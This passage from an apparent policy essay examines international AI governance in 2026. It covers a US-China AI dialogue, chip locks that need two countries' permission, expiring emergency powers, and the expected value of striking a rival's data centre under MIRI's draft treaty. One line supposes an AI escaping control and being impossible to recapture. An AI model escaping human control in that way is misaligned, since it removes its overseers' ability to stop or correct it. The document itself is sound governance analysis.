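The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small crisis of this kind, although it did not affect the major powers equally, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. Public pressure for coordination grew over the next two months. Employees published a letter on 28 July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced AI. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. That was probably the easiest promise to make quickly, because it needed nobody else's consent.

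Governments seemed to move fast as well. By 21 September, American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September, after President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

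The dialogue followed the attack on Hugging Face by about ten weeks, which is fast compared with the nearly eight months Washington and Moscow took to agree on their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. However, nobody has shown that the attack, the letter or the essay caused the dialogue. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, and the AI discussions were part of a wider trade negotiation.

The agreements also had little binding force. The accord of 29 September is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In a speech on 10 November, more than six weeks after the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had agreed to establish the incident channel, but he did not say it was working. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing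 advanced models, but he mentioned no limit on what either country could build. A meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November was due to continue the dialogue, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times adds that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

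These agreements roughly correspond to parts of the first two stages of the MIRI plan, in which countries would talk and share information. The third stage, in which they would accept limits and let others check them, is much harder. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that rival governments can set up talks within weeks, but very weak evidence about how soon they could accept binding limits. Australia's gap between accepting recommendations and legislating is a smaller example of the delay between agreement and binding rules.

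### Quick halts and slow irreversible acts

Governments could design a process that lets them stop an activity quickly but makes them move slowly on anything they can't undo. A mistaken halt usually wastes some time and money, while a mistaken pivotal act could be an irreversible catastrophe. OpenAI's rule about pausing an activity within 30 minutes of a serious alert is an example of a quick halt inside one company.

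Alexander Hamilton made a related distinction in *Federalist No. 70* (1788). He argued that the executive power of the United States should belong to one person, who could act decisively, secretly and quickly, as emergencies require. In a legislature, he thought, speed does more harm than good, because disagreement makes members think more carefully and restrains the majority. For AI, one official might have the power to pause a training run, while a much larger group would have to approve destroying a foreign data centre.

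A quick halt helps whether institutional delay is an obstacle or a safeguard. In the earlier example, a perfect review justified up to 6 months of delay at a hazard rate of 3 percent a month, so a halt that cut the rate to 1 percent would give reviewers up to 18 months. If the halt also stopped the leader's rivals, the leader's advantage would stop shrinking while officials deliberated. A halt that applied only to the leader would make that advantage shrink faster.

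**Control by two parties.** One way to make halts quick is to build chips that need regular permission from two countries to keep running, so that either country could stop a training run by withholding permission. Suppose each government would miss 20 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly stop 10 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would miss only 4 percent of dangerous runs but wrongly stop 19 percent of safe ones. That tradeoff is reasonable if a mistaken stop lasts a few days, but much worse if it lasts for years.

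Scher and colleagues mention such locks as an option if countries worry that a member will leave the treaty. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Those switches are quick but irreversible, and in a crisis each side might rush to use them first. Permission that expires and can be renewed is much safer.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made it easy to restore UN sanctions. If a participating country told the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so it could use its veto to ensure that sanctions returned, rather than to block them as usual.

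Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, on schedule. But Russia and China declared the step legally void and refused to recognise the sanctions. An automatic rule can remove the delay in deciding without making everyone obey the decision. It also lets the most suspicious participant decide for the rest, which is another form of the unilateralist's curse. This risk is tolerable for sanctions because governments can lift them.

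**Expiry dates on emergency powers.** Officials who can stop training runs or seize chips might keep those powers long after the danger has passed, so the law can make the powers expire. How well this works depends on who can renew them and how easily. American presidents must renew a national emergency every year, but they can do so themselves, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has been renewed every year since. The law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed a stricter rule, under which the legislature must approve each extension by a larger majority than the last, rising to 80 percent. A small minority could then end an emergency that had gone on too long.

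When people can't agree, automatic sanctions bring a restriction back, while an expiry date ends a power. A ban on dangerous training should probably stay in place until people agree to lift it, because an AI that escapes may be impossible to recapture. Emergency powers to search buildings or attack other countries should end unless people agree to extend them. If both had the same default, a political dispute would either end the ban or make the emergency powers permanent.

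### Stopping a rival by force

Bombing a rival's data centre is both a halt and an irreversible act, so the principle that halts should be quick and irreversible acts slow gives conflicting answers. MIRI's draft treaty mostly lets countries act quickly. If a country has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. But it doesn't need permission from the treaty's governing council, which reviews the action afterwards. That review can lead to punishment for a mistake, but it can't undo any deaths or war the action has caused.

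The treaty provides a quicker alternative to force. A country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council orders an inspection, the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues chose these deadlines hoping that countries would wait for an answer before attacking.

An illegal training run would often leave enough time for a week of questions and inspection. According to their figures, 100,000 H100s would pass the banned limit in about three hours. But a run a thousand times larger, closer to what a much more capable AI might require, would take the same chips nearly four months. If other countries noticed it in the first few weeks, the week of questions and inspection would use up little of the remaining time.

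Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a rival is secretly building a dangerous AI. If the rival is, the world has a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe without intervention. If it isn't, the world is safe. Suppose also that a strike would certainly stop the project but has a 20 percent chance of starting a catastrophic war. Doing nothing then gives a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and striking immediately gives an 80 percent chance. An inspection that revealed the truth, followed by a strike only if the rival was building the AI, would give a 90 percent chance. The government should therefore inspect first unless the chance of a catastrophe during the inspection is above about 11 percent.

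The result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure. If the rival had nuclear weapons and a strike had an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophic war, the strike would be worth only 0.20, less than the 0.30 from leaving even a definitely dangerous project alone. Under these assumptions, it is better not to strike, however long the decision takes.

Inspections can fail too. The council must approve them by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. A refusal would make other countries more suspicious, but they still wouldn't know what was inside. A country may also discover the project only days before training ends, much as the Americans discovered the Soviet bomb only after the first test. Once training is complete, the developer can copy the AI to other computers, so destroying the original data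 centre may achieve nothing.

The best way to deal with the hard case is therefore to stop a project in a way that can be reversed. Withholding permission from chips with built-in locks would be as quick as an air strike, and if the suspicion proved wrong, the other country could have its computers running again the same day. But someone has to install the locks before the crisis, and the government whose chips they could switch off has to agree.
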